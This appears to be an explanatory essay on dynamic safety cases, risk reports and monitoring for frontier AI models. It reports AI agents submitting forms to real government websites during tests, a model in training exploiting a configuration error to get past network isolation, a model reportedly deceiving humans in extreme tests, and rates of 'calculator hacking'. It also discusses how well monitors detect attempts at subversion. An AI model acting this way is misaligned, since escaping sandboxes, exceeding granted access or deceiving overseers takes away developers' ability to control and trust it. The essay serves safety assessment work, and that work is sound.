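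A simple count would have worked better here. If Anthropic had counted the forms that models submitted to real websites during tests, and set an alarm for any number above zero, the tip could have triggered it the same day. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the company as saying it has also built tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically.

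### Safety cases before and during training

Some researchers want developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to keep dynamic safety cases. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed borrowing safety performance indicators from self-driving cars. Their example concerned a model's ability to assist cyberattacks.

Through-life assurance works best for claims about what a model can do, because developers can measure those repeatedly. If users find a way of prompting the model that raises its hacking score above the limit, the claim no longer holds and someone has to act. A claim about how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring is much harder to tie to a measurement.

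OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases in 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out a policy covering training, internal use and release. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that the company's safety cases call for stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, which slows releases.

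Starting the case during training makes sense because assumptions can fail before a model has customers. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The company has also let in four outside organizations to complement its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine over four months:

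- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, which is a good start. Apollo can check the claim about internal use against operational records, but only as far as attempts are detectable. Suppose models made four attempts. If monitors catch 80% of attempts, the chance of missing all four is about one in 600. If they catch 30%, it is about one in four, so a clean record would be weak evidence that no attempts were made. AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor means that OpenAI would have to measure this detection rate again for each new model.

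Critics say the assessors will have too little access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access. The critics have a good point, because the best warning about GPT-4o in April 2025 was a few testers' feeling that something was off, and an outsider is more likely to hear about such a feeling in casual conversation than to find it in test results.

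Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Its February report, *Risk Report* (2026), sets out part of its argument as numbered claims, much like a safety case. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports that in August the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. A dynamic safety case requires this kind of revision when the evidence changes.

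But METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report in November 2026 and found that it understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Using internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

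An underestimate of this kind weakens the rest of a risk report, because every conclusion in it holds only for a limited time. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month-old report is as out of date as a year-old one used to be. A developer could address this by choosing a fixed set of tasks and deciding in advance how much improvement on them would require a new report, whatever the date.

### Harder than a car or a hospital

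ChatGPT has no operational design domain, meaning a defined set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. A robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways while engineers look for a fault. OpenAI can block some requests, but it cannot list the conditions in which people will use ChatGPT, and those conditions change. After the GPT-4o update, it admitted that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Sampling real conversations partly makes up for the lack of a defined domain, because the sample can include new uses that nobody predicted.

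The sample misses people who opt out or use temporary chats, though, and they may well be the ones with the most sensitive problems. Outside researchers usually have no access to the private data. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data, which is accurate enough for a rough independent check.

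Even a complete log would leave out what the user did after the conversation. A hospital eventually finds out whether a patient developed sepsis, but OpenAI does not normally learn whether someone who asked ChatGPT to praise hunger later stopped eating. A grader can therefore judge only whether the reply looks harmful.

A simulation can miss harms that are rare per reply but frequent across a widely used service. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous advice once in ten million replies. A service producing a billion replies a day would give such advice about 100 times a day, but a simulation of 100,000 replies would have only a 1% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, a developer would need to simulate about 30 million replies. If the grader also wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those 30 million replies would produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real cases.

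Developers can't wait for even one case of the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, so they have to rely on leading indicators, such as how often people try to get such help and how often safeguards fail under deliberate attack. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping traditional stress tests alongside their own method.

Models also change too quickly for developers to build up a long record of any one version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the four releases that Williams and colleagues studied fell within about eight months. By the time a developer knows how a model behaves, it is often preparing a replacement. The developer can still carry over a record of how wrong its forecasts have been. If earlier forecasts were usually within a factor of five, for example, it could multiply each new one by five before comparing it with a limit.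 For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, that would have raised the forecast from 1.7 to 8.5 cases per 100,000 replies. The model would then have passed a limit of ten, although the real rate was 35.2.
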